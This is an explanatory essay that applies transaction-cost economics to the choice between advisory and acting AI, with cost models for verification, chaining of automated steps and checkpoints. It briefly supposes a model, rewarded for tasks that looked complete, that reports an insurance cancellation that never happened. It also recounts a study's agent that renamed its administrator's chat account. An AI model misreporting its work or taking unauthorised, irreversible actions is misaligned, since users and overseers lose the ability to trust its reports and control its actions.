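# From AI Advice to AI Action: What Transaction-Cost Economics Predicts

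## Advice, execution and the theory of make-or-buy

An advisory AI produces information or recommendations and leaves a person to act on them. An AI with end-to-end agency carries work from instruction to finished result, and no person performs the steps between. Developers now sell both, often in the same product, and users and firms have to decide how much of a job to hand over. Since the 1930s, economists have studied a similar choice, called the make-or-buy decision, between doing an activity oneself and having an outside supplier do it. The field that grew out of this work, transaction-cost economics, explains the choice by the cost of arranging, monitoring and enforcing an exchange, as distinct from the cost of producing the thing exchanged.

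A household's car insurance is about to renew. An AI reads the existing policy, collects quotes and finds equivalent cover for less money. So far it has given advice. Someone still has to sign the new policy, pay the first premium, make sure the new cover starts before the old one ends, cancel the old policy and claim any refund the old insurer owes. Each of these is a step, the smallest unit of work that can be assigned to either a person or an AI.

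If the person takes over after the recommendation, they have to read what the AI found, work out what it implies and type the same details into another form. Letting the AI carry on removes this hand-off, but the AI then needs a payment card and authority to sign, and a mistake about the policy's exclusions leads to a binding contract rather than just a bad suggestion. The person can guard against such mistakes through verification, which means checking the AI's output before using it, but this also takes time. The AI should do the next step only if the benefit of avoiding the hand-off outweighs the added checking and errors.

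### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies need managers if prices coordinate production so well. Textbooks of the time described prices as the mechanism that moves labour and materials to their best use. Inside a company, however, a workman moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, not because prices changed.

Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This arrangement is most useful when the buyer cannot yet specify what they will need, which happens more often with labour than with goods. Firms do not grow indefinitely, because managing also has costs and managers make more mistakes as they organise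 more. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

The American economist Frank Knight had argued that people with better judgement end up directing the work of others, because nobody would guarantee another person's income without the power to direct what that person does. In "The Nature of the Firm", Coase replied that such people can simply sell their advice, as many business advisers already do, and that contractors earn an agreed sum for an agreed job without anyone directing them. He could imagine a system in which people bought all advice as they needed it, so the field's founding paper already treats an economy of pure advisers as coherent. Whether such an economy exists depends on the cost of acting on the advice.

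### Williamson's account

The idea went largely unused for two decades. When economists took it up, critics fairly complained that anyone can explain any arrangement after the fact by supposing a transaction cost of the right size. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, quoted that complaint and tried to answer it by naming the features of a transaction that make one arrangement cheaper than another.

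Williamson began with two assumptions about people, bounded rationality and opportunism. Bounded rationality means that people try to act sensibly but cannot foresee or process everything, so every complex contract has gaps. Opportunism, which he called "self-interest seeking with guile", includes misleading the other party. He assumed only that some people behave this way and that a buyer cannot easily identify them beforehand. Thirty years later, he put the point more mildly in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009). He said that most people do what they say most of the time, and that the trouble comes in the exceptions, when something unforeseen happens and the stakes are high.

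Transactions differ in three respects. The most important is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one particular relationship. A die that stamps one car maker's door panel is a specific asset, and so is an engineer's knowledge of one customer's habits. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, stress that such assets can build up unintentionally as people learn by working together. Many suppliers may compete for a contract at first, but once the winner has know-how that nobody else has, the buyer faces a single supplier. Williamson named this change the Fundamental Transformation. It allows hold-up, in which one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot move elsewhere.

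Uncertainty matters because the parties have to bargain again, from unequal positions, each time something happens that the contract does not cover. The effects of the third attribute, frequency, are less clear. If a transaction recurs often, a specialised department to handle it can repay its cost, but an outside supplier also has future business to lose and so a reason to deal fairly.

Williamson matched these attributes to three forms of governance. In a market, each side keeps its own profits, neither can give the other orders, and courts settle disputes. In a hierarchy, one owner controls both stages of production, incentives are weaker, and a common superior decides what happens when plans change. In a hybrid, which lies between the two, the parties stay independent but bind themselves with long contracts, audits or private arbitration. Tadelis and Williamson give the example of a coal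 supply agreement between two American companies that ran for thirty-two years. The theory predicts that standard goods go to the market and that transactions with specific assets and frequent surprises move into a hierarchy. Tadelis and Williamson cite Boeing as a company that did not follow this pattern. It outsourced much of the 787 Dreamliner, suffered serious delays in 2007 when its suppliers put their own problems first, and bought the fuselage supplier in 2009.

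Tadelis and Williamson also offer a small model that shows how the attributes combine. Let *s* be the probability that the buyer cannot replace the supplier when something changes, and *q* the probability that the contract will need changing. Trouble requires both, so its probability is *p* = *s* × *q*. In their worked example production costs *c* − *ge*, where *e* is the supplier's effort and *g* measures how well effort works: 2 in a market, where suppliers control their own methods, and 1 in a hierarchy. Effort costs the supplier *e*²/2. A supplier who bears a share *a* of production costs will choose *e* = *ga*. When trouble comes, adapting costs *g* + 4*a*, because suppliers with more of their own money at stake haggle harder. If the good is worth *v* to the buyer, the total surplus is

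*v* − *c* + *g*²*a* − *p*(*g* + 4*a*) − *g*²*a*²/2.

The best share *a* is then 1 − *p* in the market and 1 − 4*p* in the hierarchy, or zero once *p* passes a quarter. Putting these values into the formula gives the following surpluses, measured from *v* − *c*.

| Probability of trouble (*p*) | Market | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
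| 0.8 | −1.52 | −0.80 |

The two forms tie at one half. The numbers are arbitrary, and the model assumes that adaptation is cheaper in a hierarchy, so it is not evidence for the theory. The multiplication is useful because it reflects how a buyer has little to fear from a vague contract if it can switch suppliers overnight, or if it is locked in but nothing ever changes.

### Who owns what the contract leaves out

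Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, identified a gap in this account. It explains why dealing with an independent supplier can go badly, but not why a self-interested owner would be any easier to deal with as a self-interested employee. Their property-rights theory defines ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract does not mention. If a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies and then wants another print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. The owner will get more out of the later bargaining, and because both sides know this when they invest, the owner tends to invest too much and the other side too little. Integration therefore always has a cost, and control should go to the party whose investment matters most.

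Grossman and Hart's test case is insurance, where the asset is the client list. Some insurers own the list, so an agent who leaves must leave the clients behind. Independent agents own their lists and can move clients to another company. Grossman and Hart predicted that agents would own the list where renewals depend on the agent's continuing effort. In figures from the late 1970s and early 1980s, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where policies are short, and about 12 percent in life insurance, where clients seldom switch. These figures fit the prediction well but don't settle the matter, because another economist, Howard Marvel, had already explained part of the pattern by whether the insurer or the agent can advertise more efficiently.

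An AI that handles a household's insurance builds up a record of past policies, claims, preferences and saved logins, much like a client list. If the AI company owns that record, a user who leaves has to start over. If the user owns it and can take it to a rival, the company has less power to raise its price and less reason to spend money on learning the user's needs.

### The evidence

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, ran one of the earliest statistical tests. Using data from the American car industry and a probit model, a method for explaining yes-or-no outcomes, they found that the need for specialised know-how predicted what the manufacturers made themselves. Human skill tied manufacturers and suppliers together more than machinery did. General Motors and Ford, they concluded, were more likely to bring a component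 in-house when developing it would have given an outside supplier a lead it could exploit. Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022) reprints this conclusion.

Scott Masten studied the same question in 1984 for the components of an aerospace system, comparing parts by how specialised and how complex they were. The contractor tended to keep production in-house for parts that were both specialised and complex. Tadelis and Williamson note that this is consistent with a model in which specificity and incompleteness each strengthen the other's effect. In 1985, Paul Joskow studied coal-fired power stations. A station built at the mouth of a mine and the mine itself depend on each other, and Joskow found common ownership or long, detailed contracts in such cases, whereas an ordinary plant could choose among suppliers.

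Tadelis and Williamson cite a review by Jeffrey Macher and Barak Richman that found over 900 empirical papers published between 1980 and 2004. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson called the results "broadly corroborative". He is the theory's principal author, though he was relying on other people's reviews. Tadelis and Williamson note a more important limit in a footnote. Most studies show that markets do worse relative to firms as specificity or complexity rises, but they usually cannot measure how much the cost of either arrangement changes. There is therefore good evidence for the direction in which a boundary moves, but little for the size of the gain. The three classic studies also concern large companies buying car parts, aircraft parts and coal, which is very different from a household using a piece of software.

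### Two readings of the same hand-over

When an AI begins to sign and cancel insurance policies as well as recommend them, the theory yields two descriptions of what has happened.

For the supplier, this is vertical integration, which means bringing successive stages of production under one owner or supplier. The AI company used to provide the advice and the customer carried it out. Now the company does both. If the new insurer rejects the application, the system that compared the quotes can go straight to the second-best offer, whereas a person would have to return to the AI, explain what went wrong and begin again. Boeing sought the same gain when it bought its fuselage supplier. The more closely execution depends on the details of the advice, the stronger the case for joining them.

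From the user's side, the same event is outsourcing, because a household that used to make its own insurance arrangements now buys them. This is harmless for a single renewal, since any competent AI could do it and the user can switch next year. After five years of renewals and claims, the user may no longer know what the policies cover or how to change them, and the Fundamental Transformation has taken place without anyone planning it. By Williamson's reasoning, this growing dependence is a reason to keep the activity in one's own hands.

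So asset specificity can be a reason for or against handing over the step, depending on how it is read. Transaction-cost economics favours AI that acts only if the savings from fewer hand-offs between advice and execution exceed the cost of the user's new dependence on whoever performs both. A firm can sometimes avoid the conflict by running a model on its own machines, which is closer to making than to buying, but few households will do that.

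In a footnote, Coase noted a similar ambiguity about the telephone. Most inventions, he wrote, lower the costs of both organising work inside firms and using markets, so the telephone could make firms larger or smaller depending on which cost fell more. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, say the same of AI, which makes contracting with outsiders cheaper but also automates the monitoring and reporting that hold a large firm together. They predict a shift towards small specialised providers in fields where knowledge changes quickly, records are easy to move and common technical standards exist. This prediction assumes that the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of providers involved in it. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of market, which is a reason to wait for measurements that test this assumption before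 relying on the forecast.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) adds a distinction that the older theory had little need for, between executing a task and being responsible for it. An AI may fill in an insurance application, but the policyholder will normally still answer for a false statement in it. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that how much an organisation can hand over depends on the cost of establishing that the output is correct and defensible, and on whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else. If that cost is low and responsibility is transferable, the work can go to an outside component. Otherwise the organisation keeps control of the evidence, the review and the signature. They also describe "rule debt", which builds up unnoticed when a company puts its decision rules into informal instructions to an AI. Those rules have no owner, version history or record of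 tests, and somebody must eventually sort them out. Hydari and Muzaffar support their argument with worked illustrations and no data, and one of them works for an AI company, but the split between doing a task and answering for it is easy to recognise in practice.

Trying to escape the trade-off by letting the AI do everything and stepping in only when that is worthwhile resembles what Williamson called selective intervention. In his version, a firm buys its supplier, leaves it to run exactly as before, and intervenes only when doing so brings a net gain. If this worked, bigger firms would always be better and a single firm would run the whole economy. He argued that it fails because nobody can hold the parties to it. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits, while the former supplier takes less care of equipment it no longer owns, and the neglect is discovered late.

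Part of this argument does not apply to software, which has no profits of its own to protect, but the problem of delayed discovery remains. A user who plans to step in only when needed must know when that is, which requires either verification or a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a point at which a person must check, approve or perform something before work continues. Both bring back some of the effort that the hand-over was supposed to remove.

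### Who might take advantage

In the car industry, the possible opportunist was clearly either the parts supplier or the manufacturer buying from it. With AI there are more candidates, and safeguards that work against one may be useless against another.

The nearest equivalent of the parts supplier is the company that sells the AI. The company might raise its subscription price once customers rely on the AI, or take commission from an insurer and let that bias the AI's recommendation. An AI that only advises can be biased in the same way, but the customer can review its recommendation before signing. Competition, reputation and contract law constrain the company as they do any other supplier.

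An AI platform that routes users' requests among many businesses has a different sort of power. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that it controls how it ranks those businesses, which one it uses by default, and when it replaces one with its own product. An insurer that rebuilds its systems to suit one such platform has made a specific investment and can face hold-up. Users may not notice the hold-up, or may even gain for a while from lower prices.

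Whether the AI itself can be an opportunist is harder to say. Williamson's term assumes someone who has interests and is willing to mislead others to serve them. An AI that misreads an exclusion clause has made an error, which bounded rationality covers. But suppose a model that was rewarded in training for tasks that appeared complete reports a cancellation that never went through. The effect on the household is the same as deceit, however we describe the model's state. Klein and Wieczorek observe that delegated agents still need monitoring and that its cost can cancel the benefit of delegating. The usual remedies affect the model only indirectly, because it has no assets for a court to seize and acts to keep a customer only as far as its developers have trained it to. The remedies therefore have to target the company behind the model, or the user has to check the model's work.

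### Unavoidable demand or frictions that hold

The first of two competing answers is that demand for AI that acts is unavoidable. On this view, hand-offs take time at every step, suppliers gain customers by removing them, and anyone who does the steps by hand will pay more than a rival who does not. Dependence and hold-up may slow the change, but better models and cheaper checking will gradually overcome the resistance.

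The second answer gives more weight to friction, meaning any cost, delay or legal condition that makes handing a step to AI less attractive. Some frictions are technical and will fade. Legislatures, courts and professional bodies created others and can keep them in place. Coase gave an early example of public rules moving the boundary between firm and market. A sales tax applies when one firm sells goods to another but not when the same goods pass between departments of one firm, so it makes firms larger than they would otherwise be. However, he doubted that such taxes were the reason firms existed. A rule that requires a human signature may have a similarly limited effect, shifting the boundary without removing the pressure on it.

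Proposals to keep advanced AI advisory, often called "tool AI", can work only if the second answer, that frictions can hold, is at least partly right. They must also pass Williamson's test for any reform, which is that someone could actually put the better arrangement in place at a net gain. If the first answer is right and demand is unavoidable, we should expect checkpoints to disappear wherever AI becomes good enough at the work, and formal requirements to become a click that nobody thinks about. If frictions can hold, checkpoints should last where law or liability supports them and disappear first where only habit does.

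## The cost of handing over one more step

Someone deciding whether an AI should take the next step has two sets of costs to compare. If a person takes the step, the costs are *m*, the work itself, and *h*, the hand-off. If the AI takes it, there are four: *a*, the cost of running the AI; *v*, the cost of verification; *r*, the residual loss, or expected harm from errors that checking does not catch; and *d*, the cost of protection against dependence on the supplier. With everything in one unit, such as minutes of a person's time, handing over the step pays when

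*m* + *h* > *a* + *v* + *r* + *d*.

For the household whose AI has found cheaper car insurance, the next step might be to cancel the old policy. The figures here are invented. The person would need 10 minutes to read what the AI found and 15 to cancel, for a total of 25. If the AI cancels instead, the run costs the equivalent of 1 minute and checking the confirmation takes 6. A 2 percent chance of an unnoticed mistake that would take 300 minutes to sort out adds an expected loss of 6. Keeping its own copy of the records, so that it can change supplier later, takes the household another 3. The total is 16, so the AI should cancel the policy. If the chance of an unnoticed mistake were 6 percent, the total would be 28 and the person should do it.

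People make mistakes too, so *r* should include only the harm beyond what a person would have caused. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes measuring this extra harm by auditing finished work done with and without AI and comparing the share that contains a fault. A worker who skips the check looks faster, but whoever finds the mistake will lose some of the time that worker saved.

### What checking costs

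*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these costs for office work. The OpenAI team collected real assignments from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For a set of 220 assignments, the professionals estimated that the work took them 404 minutes on average, and another professional took 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced its version about 90 times faster than the professional. Graders preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39 percent of the time.

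If the professional reviews the AI's version once and redoes the assignment when that version falls short, the expected time is about 360 minutes: 4.5 for the AI, 109 for the review, and 61 percent of 404 for redoing the work. This reduces the speedup from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. Asking the AI again until a version passes raises the speedup to 1.39-fold. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5 percent of comparisons, asking repeatedly would have taken more than twice as long as working without AI.

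Newer models fail less often, but people still have to review their work. Lijo calculates that, at the same review time, a model that never failed would speed up this work by at most 3.6 times. Any further gain has to come from checking faster or less often. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave most of the residual loss out of their estimate. They note that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive, and experts classed about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing versions as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

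### Chaining steps together

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model what happens when people check AI's work less often. They treat production as a fixed sequence of steps, each done in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the output to another AI step without a person checking it. An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one, and a single augmented step counts as a chain of length one.

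Their example is a data scientist who must define a business question, fetch data, build an analysis, draft a report and present it. The data scientist might do the first and last steps personally and let AI do the three in between, checking only the draft report.

For each step, let *m* be the time a person needs to do it, *v* the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and *q* the probability that an attempt succeeds. After a failure the person tries again, so success takes 1/*q* attempts on average and an augmented step costs *v*/*q*. In a chain, every step has to succeed but the person checks only the last output. A chain of *n* steps therefore costs

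*v*ₙ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Each attempt at the chain now takes the same amount of time to check, however many steps the AI does. Handing the AI an earlier step makes failure more likely, but nobody has to check that step. If a person did the step instead, the chain would break there, and any AI work before it would need its own check.

This can make it worth giving AI a step that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues show this with a three-step example. Their times have no stated unit, so they are treated here as minutes.

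| Step | Manual time | Checking time | Success probability | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | Person, 25 (AI would cost 26.3) |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | Person, 6 (AI would cost 11.7) |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | AI, 4.4 (a person would cost 8) |

If each step is assigned separately to whoever does it at lower cost, the total cost is 35.4. Chaining all three steps costs 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. That is less than half as much, even though the AI fails at the middle step 70 percent of the time and needs almost four attempts on average to complete the chain.

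The saving comes from the first step, which nobody checks when it is part of the chain. AI does that step well, but checking it takes as long as doing it, so there is no point in using AI for it alone. The middle step must be included because it falls between the first step and the quick check at the end. Without the first step, including it would not be worthwhile, because a chain of the middle and last steps costs 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

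The result of the hand-over inequality therefore depends on where a step sits in the workflow. Giving a step in the middle of a chain to a person takes the person's time plus any extra checking the interruption requires. Demirer and colleagues prove that, however large a person's advantage at a step, some combination of neighbouring steps makes it cheaper to give that step to AI. Their result compares arrangements of three adjacent steps and holds the rest of the workflow fixed, so it does not show what is best for a whole job.

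### A required check and a required person

A law can require a person to check a step or to perform it, and these rules have very different costs. The table below was calculated for this reference from the three-step example. It shows the lowest cost under each rule, first with the original success probability for the middle step and then with an AI that gets that step right 90 percent of the time. If the rule requires a check, a person may perform the step instead.

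| Rule | Cost when AI succeeds at the middle step 30% of the time | Cost when it succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| A person must check the middle step's output | 16.7 | 8.5 |
| A person must check the first step's output | 35.4 | 29.9 |
| A person must check every step singly | 35.4 | 33.3 |
| A person must perform the middle step | 35.4 | 35.4 |

Requiring a check of the middle step's output splits the work into two chains. The first two steps take 3.5 / (0.95 × 0.3), or 12.3 minutes, and the last takes 4.4 minutes. The total rises by only 1.1 minutes because the first step still needs no separate check. If a person has to perform the middle step, the first step no longer has a quick check after it, and the whole time saving disappears even though that step takes the person only 6 minutes.

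The position of the checkpoint matters as much as its form. Requiring a check after the first step also brings the cost back to 35.4, because checking that step takes 25 minutes. A regulator who wants a person to check the work and still keep most of the saving should put the check where the output is quick to inspect and shows whether the earlier steps went well.

A required check also becomes harder to defend as AI improves. In the example, checking the middle step adds 7 percent to the cost when the AI is poor at that step and 64 percent when it is good. This assumes that the person spends the 3.5 minutes on the check. If they only click a button, both the cost and the protection fall almost to the level of the full chain.

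### The order of the steps

A difficult step does not always become part of a chain. Demirer and colleagues give a second example with two steps that suit AI and two that do not. The suitable steps take 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds at them 70 percent of the time. The unsuitable steps are identical to the middle step above.

If suitable and unsuitable steps alternate, a person does all four, at a total cost of 28. Using AI for a single suitable step would cost 8.6, slightly more than using a person, and chaining that step to an unsuitable neighbour would cost more still. If the two suitable steps come first, AI can do both with one check for 6 / (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2, compared with 16 for a person. Reordering the same four steps therefore lowers the total to 24.2 and shifts two of them from a person to AI.

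Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, reports an everyday example of this contrast from Peyman Shahidi, a coauthor of the model. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so several steps that suit AI can run together. A tutor does similar work but goes back and forth with the student, so few of these steps can run together without interruption.

To measure this scattering, Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index. They imagine a planner who knows in advance which steps the AI will complete on its first attempt, and who chains each unbroken run of successes unless doing it by hand is quicker. The index is the expected time this plan takes. When every step takes equally long to check and at least as long to do by hand, the order of the steps affects the index only through the sum of the products of neighbouring success probabilities, and a larger sum means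 a lower index. In the four-step example, the sum is 0.63 when the suitable steps are scattered and 0.79 when they are together.

The model also predicts that demand for AI that acts will grow unevenly. In a two-step example built from the middle and last steps above, one number represents the general quality of AI, and the difficult step requires much higher quality than the easy one. Below a quality of 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above 0.92, the firm chains both steps. Improvements between these thresholds make existing uses cheaper without moving more steps to AI. A firm that still keeps a person at some step may therefore have a lasting reason to do so, or its AI may be just short of the next threshold.

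### Evidence from occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues tested the model with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They identified the tasks people already give to AI from a dataset that matches conversations with Anthropic's Claude to the catalogue. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked a language model to order them. They then repeated two of their three tests on 525 groups of business processes, whose order practitioners had documented. For these tests, they gave each process step the labels of the most similar O*NET task.

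If chaining matters, the steps that AI does should appear next to each other. Long chains were rare, but the average run of AI steps in the occupation data was 1.45 steps, longer than when the researchers shuffled the order or reassigned tasks between similar occupations. In the business processes, the average was 1.16, again longer than in the shuffled versions.

The researchers also compared similar tasks in different occupations. After controlling for the type of occupation or activity, they found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to perform a task if it also performed the task immediately before or after it. Without those controls the figure was about 11 points, so much of the raw pattern reflects differences between kinds of work. With the controls, tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

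The results for fragmentation were mixed. In business processes where the AI-suited steps were more scattered, AI did a smaller share of the steps, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. A one-standard-deviation increase in the fragmentation index was associated with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in AI use. In the occupation data, the estimates had the expected sign but were too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the test works better where people recorded the order of steps than where a language model inferred it. That is plausible, but the business data are also limited, because the matching gave an AI-use label to only 4 percent of steps.

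None of these tests identifies a cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody randomly rearranged workflows or randomly assigned AI to some of them. The data are consistent with chaining but do not show it directly, because the labels show only that people use Claude for a task. Two neighbouring AI tasks might be a chain with one check or two separate conversations with a check after each.

### Checks that miss errors

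The model assumes that a person's check catches every failure, so repeated attempts take time but no bad result gets through, and the residual loss is zero. The case of coding agents covers how often people's checks fail in practice, but even a small failure rate changes the three-step example. The variations on that example below are also this reference's own calculations.

Suppose the person catches 95 percent of failed attempts. The average cost of the full chain drops from 15.6 to 13.6, because the person sometimes accepts a faulty result and stops. About one accepted result in eight is now faulty, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if a person did the first two steps correctly and AI did only the last. The chain still saves about 22 minutes per job, but it is worth using only if fixing a faulty result takes less than about 180 minutes. That may be true of a draft report but not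 of a binding insurance contract.

Workers can choose how much to check. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an existing fault shrinks steadily with time. If finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600, checking is worthwhile whenever more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain a fault. Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the AI fails and checks accordingly will let the same 0.85 percent through however good the AI is. A better model reduces checking time but does not reduce the remaining loss from missed faults until it is so good that checking stops. To be 95 percent confident that the model is that good, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no faults.

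Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer checking company figures in AI-written briefs. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The result supports the prediction that overconfidence in the drafts leads to less checking and more missed errors, but it isn't direct evidence about people.

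Workers may also neglect checking for reasons other than overconfidence. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how hard to check, while an employer bears some of the loss from failure. Partial delegation brings the worker no gain in this model, so a small difference in checking ability can switch someone from doing the work to delegating it with little or no checking. Better AI can then make the employer worse off, because the worker delegates when the employer would prefer otherwise. The person weighing the two sides of the inequality may leave out a residual loss that falls on someone else.

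The chain formula also assumes that checking the final output is enough to reveal a mistake in any earlier step, which matters even if people never miss anything. In the three-step example, checking the first step alone takes 25 minutes, but 4 minutes spent on the final output are assumed to reveal any mistake in that step. If the final check took more than 9.1 minutes, the chain would take longer than doing each step separately. Demirer and colleagues recognise that checking may take longer for longer chains and argue that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra time is small enough. The assumption is reasonable when, say, a thorough test can show whether a program works. It is much less reasonable for insurance, where a confirmation that the new policy has started doesn't show whether the AI overlooked an exclusion three steps earlier.

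### Failures that go together

Multiplying the success probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently. If two steps each succeed 90 percent of the time and fail independently, the chance that both succeed is 81 percent. If they always fail on the same jobs, the chance is 90 percent. A chain is therefore more reliable than the formula predicts when its steps tend to fail on the same jobs, as long as each step's own success rate stays the same.

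The evidence is mixed on whether multiplying step success rates understates reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it did in one of four conditions, where the steps of a reasoning chain shared a context and their errors had a small positive correlation. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that overall reliability falls faster than independence predicts as tasks get longer, and attributes this to positively correlated errors. That explanation cannot be right if step success rates are fixed, because positive correlation would then raise reliability. A more likely explanation is that steps get harder as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, although some of that drop may come from runs that had already gone wrong.

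Repeated attempts are a bigger problem for the model. The cost formula assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. But the AI might always manage the middle step on 30 percent of jobs and never on the rest. The success rate would still be 0.3, but retrying a job the AI can't do would be useless. Trying the full chain once and falling back on the old arrangement if it fails would cost 30.4 on average. Checking after the middle step instead, and doing the first two steps by hand if the AI has failed, would cost 30.1. Either way, most of the saving over 35.4 would be lost.

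The findings of Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggest that later AI steps are a poor substitute for a person's check. They used an AI annotator to trace where errors began in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 56 of the runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again if restored to an earlier state. Errors typically began early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run ended, and in most of those no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise reports that agents seldom notice a first mistake or recover from it. Because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, their results don't show how often chains of AI steps fail.

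### Attempts that leave something behind

Demirer and colleagues also treat AI runs as free, because many firms pay a fixed subscription. They say that a charge per run would not change the forces in the model. In the three-step example, the full chain stays cheapest as long as running the AI on each step costs less than about 1.9 minutes of the worker's pay. The computing cost of a GPT-5 deliverable in GDPval was under a dollar, against $361 for the professional's time, so treating runs as free seems fairly harmless for office work. However, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a configuration with a lower price per run can raise the cost of the whole workflow if people have to redo more of it.

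The free-run assumption is most misleading when the AI acts on the world. A failed draft can be thrown away, but a failed attempt to change insurance may leave the household with two policies or none. The three-step chain fails nearly three times for every success, so it would lose its advantage if undoing each failure took more than about 7 minutes.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own administrator's account in the company chat to "Alex Turner", then sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restarting the agent would not have restored the account's name. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

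The calculation therefore differs between AI that advises and AI that acts. Each time an advisory AI fails, the person loses some time checking its output. When the AI also makes payments, sends messages or signs documents, each failed attempt may leave something to undo as well. The person then has a reason to check just before the first irreversible step, even if checking at the end would be quicker.

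### The cost of conveying context

The hand-off cost *h* is harder to measure than checking time. Demirer and colleagues include it in their long-run model, where a firm can redraw its jobs. A worker's pay in this model reflects all the skills the job requires for all the time it takes, so narrow jobs are cheap. But each boundary between jobs adds time, because one worker has to explain to the next what they have done and why. In one example with three tasks, giving each to a different worker costs 9 if hand-offs are free and 18.5 if they are not. With hand-off costs included, giving the first two tasks to the same worker is slightly cheaper, at 18. Similarly, a professor wipes the board during a lecture even though a cleaner earns less, because finding a cleaner and explaining the task would cost more than it saved.

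The cost of a hand-off depends on when it happens. A finished design or signed specification needs little explanation, but with half-finished work the next person has to reconstruct what the last one knew. AI can reduce this cost by summarising the work so far. It can also reduce the skill a worker needs, which makes each hour spent on a hand-off cheaper. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no prediction about whether AI will lead to broader or narrower jobs.

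Giving an AI the context it needs also takes someone time. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GPT-5's instructions to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. The model did worse, particularly because it struggled to work out the missing context. So the case for handing over a step is strongest when the AI has just done the previous one and already has the information. The insurance AI that compared the quotes can already identify the policy to cancel, whereas a different AI starting from nothing might need as much explanation as a person.

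Replacing one person with several AI agents can bring the hand-offs back. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) calls the cost of keeping information usable as it passes between agents "contextual transaction cost". It includes delay, the hand-off itself, details lost in summaries, gradual changes of meaning, checking and oversight. Adding agents helps only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and extra checking exceed the added transaction cost, computing cost and risk of losing control of the process. In simulations and real runs, Liu found that arrangements copied from human teams often did worse when they added hand-offs that lost information, and that agents working from a shared record did better. The weights in Liu's formula for this trade-off have no general values, so the formula is more useful as a list of what to measure than as a way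 to calculate whether adding agents will help.

### When partial automation is cheaper

In the chaining model, AI does either all of a step or none of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. For example, a radiology system might narrow a long list of possible findings to a few, and the radiologist would choose from those.

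The firm decides how accurate a system to build. Greater accuracy saves more labour, but each further improvement costs more than the last because removing the remaining errors takes more and more data and computing. If the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, the firm stops there and a person handles the rest of the work. If each improvement saves more than it costs until the system reaches the accuracy the task requires, full automation is cheapest. If the system would cost more than it could save at any level of accuracy, the firm builds nothing.

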